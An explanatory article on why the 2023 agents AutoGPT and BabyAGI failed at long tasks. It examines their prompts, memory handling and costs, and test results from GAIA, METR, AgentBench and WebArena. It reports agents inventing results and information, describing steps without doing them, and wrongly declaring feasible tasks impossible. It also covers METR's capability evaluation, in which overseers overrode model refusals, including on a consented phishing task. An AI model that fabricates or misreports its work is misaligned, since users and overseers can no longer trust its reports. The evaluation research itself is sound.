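# Why AutoGPT and BabyAGI failed at long tasks

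## How AutoGPT and BabyAGI worked

AutoGPT and BabyAGI are two open-source programs from the spring of 2023. Each runs a language model in a loop so that it pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing it. The user typed in a goal, and the program sent a series of requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, feeding the answers into later requests. In the *Fortune* article *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, Kahn (2023) wrote that such a program could plan and carry out a campaign to grow a Twitter following, or create and run a content marketing business. In practice, both programs repeated actions, reported work they had not done, lost track of the goal and rarely finished long tasks.

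AutoGPT and BabyAGI may have failed at long tasks because the language model lacked an ability that those tasks need. The program around the model may also have left out information the model needed, given it no means to act, or accepted its answers without checking them. Some failures may have had both causes, with a weakness in the model that a more careful program would have caught. The distinction matters for what the episode shows about agency in language models, because failures caused by the model are evidence of what such models could do in 2023, while failures caused by the program should disappear once somebody writes a better one. Telling the causes apart requires knowing what each program sent to the model and what it did with the reply.

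### The parts of the machine

The *model* takes in a text, called the prompt, and writes a continuation. Its weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed throughout a run, so earlier requests don't change how the model works. For the twentieth request to take account of what happened in the fifth, the twentieth prompt has to include the relevant text.

Models read and write text in *tokens*, units of about three quarters of an English word. The *context window* is the maximum number of tokens a model can consider in one call. Text that does not fit does not affect the reply.

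Everything in an agent except the model is the *scaffold*, an ordinary program that includes the prompts, loop, memory, tools and stopping rules. The scaffold runs an *agent loop*, in which it builds a prompt, sends it to the model, acts on the reply, and includes the result in a later prompt. One pass through this loop is a *step*.

A *tool* is a command that the scaffold carries out for the model, such as searching the web or writing a file. The model can only write text, so when it writes a search command, the search happens only if the scaffold recognises the command and runs it. The result of a real search is *outside feedback*, which is information about an action that comes from the world or a program rather than from the model's own text.

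Both agents also used a *vector store*, a database that turns each stored text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar content get similar embeddings. Given a query, the database returns the stored texts whose embeddings are closest to the query's. IBM's *What is BabyAGI?* explains that BabyAGI stores the results of finished tasks in this database and retrieves context from them for the next task.

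### Two releases within a week

Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, uploaded Auto-GPT (later AutoGPT) to GitHub on 30 March 2023. His company, Significant Gravitas, wanted to apply software techniques from video games in other fields, according to Kahn. Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* describes the project as an experimental application to showcase what GPT-4 can do, but the goals in its prompts were more ambitious. *AutoGPT's Prompt*, a blog post from 19 April 2023, reproduces the text that its writer found the program sending to the model. This text gives the model the role of "Entrepreneur-GPT" and the goals of increasing net worth, growing a Twitter account, and developing and managing multiple businesses autonomously.

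BabyAGI was created by Yohei Nakajima, a partner at the Seattle venture capital firm Untapped Capital and by his own account more an investor than a software developer. People were then trying out ChatGPT as a startup "co-founder" that produced business ideas and plans for a human to act on. In *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public*, an interview for the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Nakajima recalled asking himself, "Could you just remove the person from that equation?" He set out to prototype an autonomous startup founder over a weekend. He gave Fast Company Middle East a slightly different but compatible account, in which he wanted to automate his routine work as an investor by copying his own habits. He tackles the first task on his list in the morning, adds new tasks during the day, and reviews and reprioritises them at night. The loop he wrote for BabyAGI follows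 this routine almost exactly.

Nakajima shared his first version, the "Task-Driven Autonomous Agent", on Twitter on 28 March 2023. GPT-4 wrote an accompanying article from the code. Its abstract, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation as *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*, describes a system for "a wide range of tasks across diverse domains". Pinecone is a commercial vector store, and LangChain is an open-source toolkit for linking prompts together. A friend who saw the tweet called the idea "babyAGI", after artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Nakajima then published a cut-down script under that name. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists the GitHub repository as created on 3 April (UTC).

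The BabyAGI script had only 140 lines (105 of code, 13 of comments and 22 blank), according to the introductory file of Nakajima's *babyagi* (2023), which survives in another user's copy. Nakajima said he did not mean to imply that this was AGI. The same file lists GPT-3.5 as the default model, though users could choose another, whereas the original agent of 28 March used GPT-4. A report that "BabyAGI failed" may therefore concern either model, and the two differed a good deal in ability.

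Press articles at the time sometimes used "AutoGPT" for every program of this kind, including BabyAGI. Here the name refers only to Richards' program. Neither project still exists in its 2023 form. Nakajima has moved the original BabyAGI to an archive and uses the old address for a different framework. According to the VIPS teaching site, Significant Gravitas has turned to a managed product, the AutoGPT Platform, and the first script remains in the project's version history.

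### One step of AutoGPT

The fullest public account of an early AutoGPT prompt is *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. Its writer extracted the prompt from the program, then spent a night pasting it into GPT-4 and doing the scaffold's work by hand. The replies below therefore come from GPT-4 but not from an automatic run of AutoGPT, and the writer fixed some faults along the way. Where the prompt overlaps with the shorter extract in *AutoGPT's Prompt*, the two match except for small differences such as a "~" before a number.

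The prompt opens with a name and a role, in this case "Story-GPT", an AI that writes stories autonomously. It then gives instructions to always make decisions independently, without seeking help from the user, and to pursue simple strategies without legal complications. A numbered list of goals follows. The forum example has only one goal, to write a short story about flowers.

Four constraints come next. The first gives the limit on short-term memory as about 4,000 words, some 5,300 tokens, and advises the model to save important information to files immediately. This line only informs the model. The scaffold controls how much of the past goes into each prompt, and the model must use a step to write a file. The second constraint oddly suggests that thinking about similar events will help the model remember, which makes sense only because the vector store looks up old entries by their similarity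 to recent text. The third reads "No user assistance", and the fourth restricts the model to the commands in the prompt.

Under the "no user assistance" rule, AutoGPT's command list included no way to ask the user what an unclear assignment meant, as a person would. The main addition in the forum writer's redesign was a command named "ask", which let the model put a question to the user and wait for the answer.

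This version had twenty commands. One ran a Google search, and another visited a web page to answer a particular question. Five handled files, one copied a code repository, and four dealt with program code. Others let the model generate an image, send a tweet, and start, message, list or delete other GPT agents. The last two on the list let it do nothing or declare the task complete, which shut the program down.

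Only some of these commands, such as Google search, brought in information from outside the language model. Starting an agent made another call to a language model, GPT-3.5 according to the prompt, so the result was more model text. Less obviously, the command to evaluate code also returned model text, because it passed the code to a language model, which guessed the output. In the forum run, GPT-4 had to choose the best of eight story ideas with ratings from 2 to 5. It wrote a short Python program to find the highest rating and used this command to evaluate it. The forum writer pointed out that GPT-4 might as well have made the choice itself. A separate command did execute Python files.

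After the commands, the prompt lists resources (internet access, long-term memory, helper agents, file output) and four rules for "performance evaluation". Under these rules, the model should review its actions continuously, criticise its own behaviour "constantly", reflect on past decisions, and use few steps because every command has a cost. Commands did cost money, since OpenAI charged the user for each call.

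AutoGPT's prompt ends by requiring the model to reply in JSON, a format with labelled fields that an ordinary program can read without interpreting their contents. The first reply in the forum run filled in the fields as follows.

| Field | Required content | GPT-4's first reply, in summary |
|---|---|---|
| text | the current thought | It needs to write a short story about flowers |
| reasoning | the grounds for it | The user set this task and presumably wants something original and coherent |
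| plan | a short long-term plan | Seven points, from research on flower meanings to a tweet with the story and a picture |
| criticism | constructive self-criticism | Avoid plagiarism and clichés; do not make the story too complex |
| speak | a summary for the user | It will research, write and edit the story, then send it |
| command | one command and its arguments | A Google search for types of flowers and their meanings |

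The scaffold executed only the command, but the other fields could still affect the run. A model writes from beginning to end, so a command placed after the reasoning can depend on it, and the forum writer found that removing the reasoning field caused problems. The scaffold also saved the whole reply, so the plan and the criticism could reappear in later prompts.

The same model wrote the criticism field in the same reply as the command, before the scaffold had carried the command out. The criticism could therefore only address what the model intended to do, and it contained no outside feedback. In the flower run, GPT-4 warned itself about clichés before any story existed. The forum writer doubted that the program needed such remarks.

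The scaffold then ran the search, which returned a list of roses and their meanings, such as white for purity and yellow for jealousy. It saved the model's reply and the search result in memory as a single string. To begin the second step, it added entries from memory to the next prompt, followed by the recent conversation and a standing instruction to determine the next command in the required format.

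Even this short run exposed faults in the program. The reply was in both the memory entry and the conversation history, so it apparently went into the next prompt twice and wasted scarce space, though the forum writer said he might have overlooked code that removed the duplicate. A second fault appeared when GPT-4 started a helper agent to think up story ideas. The scaffold did not pass on the list of flower meanings that the main agent had just researched, so the helper would have worked without it unless GPT-4 happened to copy it into the instructions. The forum writer added an argument for such material and reran the step, and this time GPT-4 included the list. He later dropped helper agents altogether, which he estimated cut the number of model calls roughly in half. These are one developer's observations on a single small task, but they show that some of AutoGPT's problems were ordinary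 programming faults that could be fixed without changing GPT-4.

### One cycle of BabyAGI

BabyAGI had no command list. Its scaffold kept a written list of tasks and worked on it from the top. The most readable version of the code is a port, a rewrite for another toolkit, in LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*. Nakajima's own description of the loop has the same steps in the same order, and a set of user notes titled *BabyAGI*, which apparently copies a prompt straight from the original source, has the same wording for the creation of new tasks apart from a corrected article. In outline the port does this:

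```
task_list = ["Make a todo list"]

repeat:
    task      = remove the first item from task_list
    result    = MODEL(execution prompt: objective, earlier tasks, task)
    save result in the vector store, under the name of task
    new_tasks = MODEL(creation prompt: objective, task, result, task_list)
    append new_tasks to task_list
    task_list = MODEL(prioritisation prompt: objective, task_list)
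```

Nakajima called the three model calls in each cycle the "execution agent", the "task creation agent" and the "prioritization agent". The prompts describe them as specialists, and one refers to the objective of "your team". In the code, all three are calls to the same model with different instructions. The execution agent's output reaches the task creation agent only because the scaffold pastes it into the next prompt.

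The execution prompt is very short. It contains a statement that the model is an AI that performs one task based on the objective, followed by the objective, a few earlier tasks that the scaffold has fetched from the vector store, the current task, and the word "Response". The scaffold stores whatever the model writes next as the result and treats the task as finished.

To create new tasks, the model receives more information: the objective, the latest result, the task that produced it, and the tasks still open. It must use the result to create new tasks that don't overlap with the open ones. The model gets this instruction every time, with no mention that new tasks might be unnecessary.

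The third call reorders the task list. The model receives the names of all open tasks, and the prompt tells it to clean up their formatting, rank them with the objective in mind, and not remove any. No code enforces the ban on removing tasks. In the port, the scaffold replaces its list with the text the model returns, split into lines at the numbers, rather than sorting its existing list by the model's ranking. If the model drops, rewords or invents a task, the altered version becomes the list, and no other copy exists for comparison.

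The basic version of BabyAGI had no tools. Kahn noted that Nakajima's original "didn't actually execute its responses", and LangChain describes BabyAGI as an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". If the task was to look up the temperature in San Francisco, the scaffold could not look it up, but the model could still write down a temperature. After the user typed in the objective, no further information entered the run. The model produced every result, new task and change in task order from that objective and its own earlier text.

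Other developers soon closed this gap. The first example in LangChain's *BabyAGI*, a later JavaScript port, runs without tools and, according to the accompanying text, produces a list of tasks but no concrete results. A second example replaces the execution prompt with a small agent that can search the web and leaves the rest of the loop unchanged. "BabyAGI" can therefore mean a program that only writes about tasks or one that can do some of them. If the basic version invented its results, that was partly because it had no tools.

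### One command at a time, or a written list

AutoGPT wrote a plan in every reply, while BabyAGI kept a task list that it added to and reordered after every task. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* says that AutoGPT plans each step individually, while BabyAGI plans a sequence all at once and then acts on it. That is a fair first approximation, but it leaves out AutoGPT's written plans and BabyAGI's changes to its list.

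AutoGPT and BabyAGI used plans differently. In AutoGPT, the plan was only text in the model's reply. The scaffold did not track progress through it or compare the next command with it, and the model could write a different plan at the next step. At each step, the model chose one command based on its role, its goals and as much of the history as the scaffold had put into the prompt. In BabyAGI, the task list determined what the system did next. The scaffold took the top item as the next task without first having the model check whether it still made sense. The execution call handled only that item, while two other calls maintained the list and so determined the direction of the run.

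The two designs are prone to different mistakes. AutoGPT may repeat a command if the model doesn't recognise from the prompt what it has already done. BabyAGI removes each task from the list before working on it, which should prevent such repetition. However, when the model writes new tasks, it can add the same one again in different words, and a poor task stays on the list until its turn comes.

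AutoGPT stopped when the model judged that the goals were met and chose the command for a completed task. BabyAGI had no such command. Nakajima described the script as an infinite loop and warned users of high charges if they left it running. In the LangChain port, the loop ends only at a maximum number of cycles, and without one, according to a comment in the code, it "will keep on going forever". Neither scaffold had its own test for whether the story, report or business existed.

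## How often agents of this kind finished their tasks

Neither AutoGPT nor BabyAGI could check its own results, so evidence of how often such agents succeeded comes from tests where someone else knew the right answer or inspected the work. Four tests from 2023 are especially informative. GAIA used AutoGPT itself, while researchers in the other three wrote their own, simpler agent loops around GPT-4 and other models. None of the four included BabyAGI. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) also tested AutoGPT, on simulated shopping and household tasks.

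### AutoGPT on GAIA

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions that are easy but tedious for a person. Each has one short correct answer, which a program compares with the agent's. One question from Level 1, the easiest level, asks how many patients a 2018 clinical trial on acne enrolled, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health. The person who wrote it took eight minutes to find the site, search for the trial, check its date and read the number. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions can take any number of either.

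AutoGPT used GPT-4 and chose its own tools. For comparison, the researchers gave the same questions to GPT-4 without tools, and to GPT-4 in ChatGPT with plugins (add-ons for jobs such as browsing the web or running code). A researcher picked the plugins for each question. The human scores come from the people who checked the questions.

| | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) | Average minutes per question, Levels 1 and 2 |
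|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without tools | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.19 and 0.15 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 and 11.7 |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.65 and 0.53 |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 and 10.5 |

AutoGPT's percentages work out to 21 correct answers on Level 1 and one on Level 2, or just under 5% of all the questions. GPT-4 without tools reached about 4%, partly because it remembered useful facts from its training. The agent loop and web access therefore added almost nothing overall, although AutoGPT spent slightly longer on each question than a person did. The paper's text describes AutoGPT as disappointing next to plain GPT-4 on Level 1, but its table shows AutoGPT slightly ahead, by about eight questions.

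With hand-picked plugins, GPT-4 answered about 24 Level 2 questions correctly. This suggests that AutoGPT's scaffold held the model back, since the same model did better in a different program. The comparison isn't clean, because a person chose the plugins, while AutoGPT had to choose its own tools. Mialon and colleagues suspected that AutoGPT's prompt and text-generation settings were at fault, and they wanted a new evaluation. Unfamiliarity with the program is an unlikely explanation, since one of them worked at AutoGPT. GPT-4 failed every Level 3 question under all three arrangements.

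The paper gives no step limit for AutoGPT, and GAIA scores only the final answer, so the results don't show whether a failed run got stuck or ended with a confident wrong answer. They also allow only a guess about how BabyAGI would have done. Its basic version had no tools, so it would have had to answer from the model's memory, much as plain GPT-4 did.

Later agents have done far better on GAIA. In *Long Term Memory* (2024), the developers of Omne, an agent framework built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, reported a score of 40.53% on its test set. The best result in the GAIA table of *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) is 64.8%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on the 165 public questions. That table dates from October 2025, and newer models have probably beaten that score.

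### Twelve practical tasks

METR, a research organisation then named ARC Evals, wanted to know whether an agent could earn money, acquire computing power, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, chose twelve tasks that they considered easier than doing all this in the real world. They built four agents, three with versions of GPT-4 and one with Anthropic's Claude. The agents ran much the same loop as AutoGPT, and three could also browse the web and hand subtasks to fresh copies of the model.

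The agents had no fixed number of steps. A run ended when the agent returned an answer or was clearly not going to finish, for example because it was stuck in a loop. One run lasted more than a hundred actions.

The four agents succeeded in 9 of 48 runs, all on the four easiest tasks. All four agents found a password in a file system. Two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up a vote count on Wikipedia, and one listed the ten most-read BBC articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, counting the dogs in a picture and installing an open-source language model on a rented server.

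When a model refused a task as unethical, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a statement that the model would make a plan, and the run continued. Overseers also stepped in when the browsing tool malfunctioned, so refusals and broken tools explain little of the low score.

Kinniment and colleagues briefly described what went wrong in each run. In 11 of the 39 unfinished runs, the description mentions a loop or a repeated mistake. Some agents made up information, such as the names and email addresses of a company's new employees, and one described the steps of its task without carrying them out. Many of the other runs failed because of one ordinary error that the agent never found, such as not saving the key file for a server or not starting the service that was meant to run a script. Agents also misread error messages. One concluded that its login details were invalid, but the report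 notes that the real cause in such cases can be a mistake in the code or missing software.

The longest account describes a GPT-4 agent that had to obtain a Harvard student's password with a fake email (the student had agreed to take part). The agent gave the research to a helper without mentioning Harvard, and the helper looked up a different person with the same name, so the main agent tailored its email to the wrong person. It also built an unconvincing copy of the Harvard login page from a summary of the original, then got stuck clicking the wrong element on a web-hosting site. As with AutoGPT's helper agents, leaving out the information was a model error that a different scaffold could have prevented.

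Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents often proposed plausible plans and carried out many individual steps, but failed when difficulties arose in complex tasks. They stressed that the results apply to these four agents and don't show the most the models could do, because in their experience the quality of the scaffold made a significant difference. The model's training may also have mattered, since the released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed a few more tasks than a pre-release version.

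### How runs ended in AgentBench

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a much larger test, lets us count how runs ended. It put 27 models through the same simple loop in eight environments, including a Linux computer, a card game and a text game about household chores. At each turn, the model wrote a thought and an action, then received a response from the environment. The paper mentions AutoGPT and BabyAGI as examples of public interest in agents but did not test either.

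The table shows GPT-4's scores alongside how runs ended across all 27 models. "Turns" is the researchers' estimate of how many exchanges a problem needs.

| Environment | Turns | GPT-4's score | Ended normally | Step limit | Invalid format | Invalid action | Context limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 8 | 42.4 | 75.0% | 23.9% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Database | 5 | 32.0 | 37.9% | 8.0% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
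| Knowledge graph | 15 | 58.8 | 30.1% | 67.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Card game | 30 | 74.5 | 51.2% | 0.0% | 38.5% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 25 | 16.6 | 14.0% | 82.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Household chores | 35 | 78.0 | 13.1% | 22.1% | 0.0% | 64.1% | 0.7% |
| Web shopping | 5 | 61.1 | 54.9% | 27.8% | 17.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Web browsing | 10 | 29.0 | 56.6% | 35.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% |

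The operating system, database and household chore scores are percentages of tasks solved. The other scores measure different things, such as games won or partial progress. The web-browsing score is the percentage of individual steps that were correct. Even the best models completed fewer than 10% of whole browsing tasks.

GPT-4 solved 78% of the household tasks, which need about 35 turns, but only 32% of the database tasks, which need about five, so the number of steps alone doesn't explain why agents failed. The model also made a large difference, as GPT-3.5 solved only 16% of the household tasks in the same loop.

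One household task was to put a clean bar of soap on the countertop. GPT-3.5 repeatedly opened and closed the first cabinet. GPT-4 searched the cabinets, sinks and toilet, then reported that the room contained no soap and the task had failed. The environment had no command for giving up, so it returned "Nothing happens", and GPT-4 kept looking and found the soap on the countertop. If the model had used AutoGPT's command for a completed task at that point, AutoGPT's scaffold would have shut down before the model could correct its mistake.

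On the operating-system tasks, 75% of runs ended normally, meaning the model submitted an answer or declared the task complete, but the average score across all models was 10.8%. In roughly six out of seven of the runs that ended normally, the answer was wrong or the work was unfinished.

The step limit was the most common reason for a run to end early. It accounted for 24.9% of all runs by commercial models, compared with 6.0% for invalid format, 4.6% for invalid action and 3.0% for the context limit. Liu and colleagues also counted runs in which the model repeated itself for many turns, and they saw this category as a sign of weak reasoning and decision-making. However, the operating-system tasks had a default limit of eight rounds, the same number the researchers estimated a problem would need, so some of those runs may have just needed more rounds.

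Invalid format means that the scaffold could not read the model's reply. This happened in more than half of the database runs, where the scaffold checked the format strictly and allowed no retries. In one case, GPT-4 explained how to change a database entry instead of issuing the command in the required form. The model made the mistake, but a scaffold that allowed a retry might have saved the run.

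The scaffold left out old messages to cut the conversation to about 3,500 tokens, so only two older OpenAI models, with windows of 2,048 tokens, ever hit the context limit. The other models may have lost information they needed, but the low figures for the context limit do not include failures of that kind.

### GPT-4 on working websites

For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and a system for managing a shop's web pages. They wrote 812 tasks for them, such as finding when the user last bought shampoo or posting a question in the right part of the forum. A program checked the outcome, for example by looking for the post. The scaffold stopped a run after 30 steps, or earlier if the model repeated the same action more than three times on an unchanged page or produced three invalid actions in a row.

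GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the WebArena tasks. Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170, averaging less than two minutes per task. The survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) gives a lower figure of 10.59% for the best GPT-4 agent, probably from an earlier version of the WebArena paper.

GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks only after the researchers removed an instruction to answer "N/A" if it believed a task was impossible. With the instruction, it completed 11.70% and wrongly declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. A few tasks really were impossible, and GPT-4 recognised fewer of them without the instruction.

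A single sentence in the scaffold therefore lowered GPT-4's score by almost three percentage points. Its better score was still about 64 points below the students'. That gap isn't all due to the model, because the scaffold also gave it very little information. Each prompt contained the task, the current page and only the most recent action, so GPT-4 could not see its earlier actions.

GPT-4 was also inconsistent. The researchers made many of the tasks by filling different names into the same template. GPT-4 solved every version of only four of the 61 templates on which the GPT models had some success. For instance, copying one named code project was easy, but copying all of Facebook's projects required repeating the same operations many times.

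WebArena scores have also risen since 2023. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the leading agents at around 35–45%, but the record may be higher because handbook figures tend to lag behind the latest results.

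## What the agents could remember

In WebArena, GPT-4's prompts included only the most recent of its past actions. AutoGPT and BabyAGI stored far more. AutoGPT kept a full history of its messages, and both programs saved results in a vector store. But the model could use this text only if the scaffold copied it into the current prompt.

### How AutoGPT filled its prompt

In an early version of AutoGPT's source code, every prompt starts with the fixed instructions, followed by the date and time and then the memories the scaffold has retrieved from the vector store. Recent messages come next, oldest first, and the prompt ends with the standing instruction to determine the next command.

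The scaffold works out how much text to include as follows.

1. It takes the token limit for the call and reserves 1,000 tokens for the model's reply.
2. It fetches up to ten memories and counts the tokens in the instructions, the date and the memories together. While the total is above 2,500, it removes the last memory on the list and counts again.
3. It adds the length of the closing instruction.
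4. It goes back through the message history from the newest message, adding one at a time, and stops at the first message that does not fit.

AutoGPT's goals and list of commands stayed in every prompt, however long the run. When AutoGPT lost track of its goal, the goal was still in the context window. The record of earlier work dropped out, starting with the oldest messages.

The last rule could also remove the newest information. The newest message was normally the result of the latest command. If the model issued a command to read a long file and the contents exceeded the available space, the scaffold stopped at that message and added no history at all. The vector store's entry for that step held the same contents, but it would also exceed the 2,500-token limit. The model would then receive its instructions and a request for the next command, with no sign that it had just read the file,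 and might well issue the same command again.

### How many steps fit

Most GPT-4 users in spring 2023 had the version with a context window of 8,192 tokens. AutoGPT's configuration file set default limits of 8,000 tokens for GPT-4 and 4,000 for GPT-3.5, which users could change.

Each step adds three messages to the history: the standing instruction, the model's reply and the result of the command. In the forum writer's flower run, these total roughly 400 tokens, including nearly 300 for the reply. The step is small because the search returned only a short list of roses. A result of 1,000 tokens would bring the total to about 1,300. The table shows how many past steps of each size fit when the instructions and memories use their full 2,500 tokens.

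| | Limit of 8,000 tokens | Limit of 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved for the reply | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Instructions, date and memories | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Closing instruction (estimate) | 20 | 20 |
| Left for past messages | 4,480 | 480 |
| Past steps of 400 tokens that fit | 11 | 1 |
| Past steps of 1,300 tokens that fit | 3 | 0 |

At the higher limit, an agent's history at its fiftieth step could hold the last eleven steps if they were short, or the last three if they were longer. At the lower limit, it could hold one short step. If the last command had returned 1,000 tokens, the history would be empty because that result would not fit.

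AutoGPT's prompt gave the model's short-term memory as about 4,000 words. But the space guaranteed for past messages was only about 3,400 words with GPT-4's limit and about 360 with GPT-3.5's. A model that relied on the stated figure when deciding what to save to a file would have saved too little.

AutoGPT's main loop used the lower limit of 4,000 tokens. An early copy of the code passes this limit to every call that chooses a command, and a programmer noted in a comment beside that line that it hardcodes GPT-3.5. The function that receives the limit also calls the "fast" model, which was GPT-3.5 by default. Users could switch it to GPT-4, but the limit was a separate setting, so anyone who changed only the model left about half of GPT-4's window unused.

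Users may not have known which model they were running. In April 2023, Shorten and Hwang wrote in *Giving Auto-GPT Long-Term Memory with Weaviate* that AutoGPT used GPT-4 to generate text, with GPT-3.5 as an option. According to the later release notes for AutoGPT 0.4.4, GPT-4 was once again the default "smart" model, and the program now used it consistently to choose commands. Reports of failure from the first months may therefore describe runs in which the scaffold had selected the weaker GPT-3.5, with its smaller space for one or two past steps, even where the user believed that GPT-4 was running.

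### Every step in the prompt twice

The source code confirms the forum writer's suspicion that each reply entered the next prompt twice. The function that calls the model adds each reply to the message history. The main loop then saves the reply and the command's result together in the vector store, and also adds the result to the history. Nothing in either file checks for overlap between the two, so the prompt could contain both the reply and the result twice.

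The way AutoGPT searched its memory made such duplicates almost certain. The scaffold used the text of the last nine messages, which covered the last three steps, as its query and retrieved the ten most similar entries from the vector store. The closest matches were likely to be the entries for those same steps.

With GPT-4's limit and short steps, the history had room for everything up to the twelfth step, so until then every memory from the vector store repeated something already in the prompt. The store could add something new from the thirteenth step, but there was only room for around four short entries, because the instructions took up about 900 tokens and left 1,600 for memories. If three of the entries repeated the latest steps, only one could cover anything older.

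Three duplicate memory entries used more than 1,100 tokens, nearly enough for three more steps. AutoGPT also saved some useless text. When the user pressed "y" to approve a command, it recorded "GENERATE NEXT COMMAND JSON" in the memory entry as human feedback.

The remedy is to move a message into long-term memory only when it leaves the history. A developer named Anshler found the same duplication in LangChain's port of AutoGPT and made this change in *langchain-autogpt-with-modified-memory-management*, which moves the oldest messages to the vector store once the history exceeds 1,000 words. Anshler claims that this version uses far fewer tokens but gives no measurements. The forum writer went further in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt* and kept only the conversation in its original order, because he had seen no need for a separate store of past episodes. He had completed only one task by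 then, and it was too short to test whether a store helps once the early steps no longer fit in the prompt.

The "long term memory" mentioned in AutoGPT's prompt normally lasted for a single run, so even a well-designed store would not have carried lessons from one task to the next by default. According to AutoGPT's *Memory* documentation page, the program wiped most kinds of memory whenever it started. Only users of the Redis database could keep theirs, by changing a setting.

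### BabyAGI's memory of task names

BabyAGI's scaffold kept no message history, so the execution call could get earlier work only from the vector store. LangChain's port saves the full text of each result in the store, labeled with the task's name. Before each new task, it searches the store and passes the model only the labels of up to five entries. For example, the prompt lists "Gather data on the expected temperature range for the day" as a completed task but doesn't include the temperatures.

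The sample run printed with the port, which had the objective of writing a weather report for San Francisco, shows the effect. When told to gather temperature data, the model gave a range of 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Its next task was to check current conditions, and it gave the day's range as 60 to 70 degrees. The model made up both ranges, and they disagree because the second prompt did not contain the first answer.

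The run ended at its limit of three cycles. Two later tasks on the list were to create the weather report and to publish it. If the scaffold had reached the publishing task, it could have given the model the name of the task that created the report, but not the report itself.

A second fault was that the port always searches with the overall objective, whatever the current task is. In the weather run, the query was "Write a weather report for SF today" in every cycle. A task about rain therefore got the five results whose wording was closest to the objective, whether or not they were about rain. Once the store held more than five results, a new one reached the prompt only if it was closer to the objective than one of the existing five, so the same task names could appear in the prompt for one task after another.

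The original script very probably did the same. A comment in the port refers to storing results in Pinecone, the database Nakajima used, although the port uses FAISS. The port also sorts the retrieved entries by score, highest first. That order is correct for a similarity score such as Pinecone's, but the port's FAISS index measures distance, so the least similar of the five entries comes first. Both details look like leftovers from the original code, so the retrieval code around them is probably original too.

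BabyAGI lost information because of how its code built the prompt, not because the context window was too small. An execution prompt in the weather run, with its objective, task and list of names, came to well under 200 tokens, a small fraction of what GPT-3.5 could accept. The results were already in the database. With a few lines of code and no change to the model, a programmer could have included them alongside the names and used the current task as the search query.

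The task creation call received the full text of the latest result, so information could also be passed on in the wording of new tasks. If the model wrote "Compare the range of 55 to 68 degrees with the historical average", the figures would reach a later prompt. In the sample run, the new task was "Compare the expected temperature range to the historical average", without the figures.

### What each step cost

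OpenAI charged for the text it received as well as for the text the model produced, so every past message in a prompt cost money again at each step. Xiao (2023), in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, estimated the bill two weeks after AutoGPT's release. GPT-4 with the 8,000-token window cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of prompt and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of reply. Xiao assumed that each step filled the window, with 80% of the tokens in the prompt and 20% in the reply:

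- prompt: 6,400 tokens × $0.03 / 1,000 = $0.192
- reply: 1,600 tokens × $0.06 / 1,000 = $0.096
- one step: $0.192 + $0.096 = $0.288
- 50 steps: 50 × $0.288 = $14.40

Xiao wrote that 50 steps were not uncommon for a small task, but gave no data for this. The estimate for a single step is also somewhat high, because replies in the flower run were closer to 300 tokens than 1,600. The largest prompt the source code allows at GPT-4's limit is 7,000 tokens. With that prompt and a 300-token reply, a step costs $0.228 and 50 steps cost $11.40. Prompts account for more than 90% of that cost. The first few steps would cost less because they have little history to send, and a user running GPT-3.5 would have paid much less.

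The user paid the $14.40 whether or not the agent succeeded. That might be a reasonable price for a finished task, but if one attempt in five worked, each success would cost $72 on average, and someone would still have to find out which attempt it was. Xiao cites users whose agents were stuck in a loop after running all night. A second full-length call to check each step would have doubled the bill to $28.80. Even saving a fact to a file and reading it back took two steps, or $0.58 at Xiao's price.

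AutoGPT could not save a successful series of actions as a procedure to run again. Xiao gives the example of a user who pays for a Christmas recipe and then wants one for Thanksgiving. Only the festival changes, but the user has to pay for the whole search again.

### Why AutoGPT dropped the vector databases

AutoGPT at first let users store its memories in a local file or in one of four databases, Pinecone, Milvus, Weaviate and Redis. According to the notes for AutoGPT's *v0.4.0 Release*, the project removed Pinecone, Milvus and Weaviate because work on the memory system had made them incompatible, and the removal of Redis was temporary. By 5 June 2023, Shorten and Hwang, who worked for the company behind Weaviate, had added a note to their article telling users to stay on version 0.3.1 if they wanted to use Weaviate. The documentation later listed all four databases as removed, with any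 return "subject to discussion".

The stated reason for dropping the outside databases was that the maintainers were rewriting the memory code, and the connections to those databases no longer worked with it. RogerWoods's blog post *AutoGPT gives up vector databases, Do we still need them?* adds that one maintainer, Reinier van der Leer, had asked other developers in May what the different storage options were worth. He was considering dropping everything except the local file while trying to build a new version for Redis. RogerWoods guesses that the databases cost more to run and maintain than they were worth.

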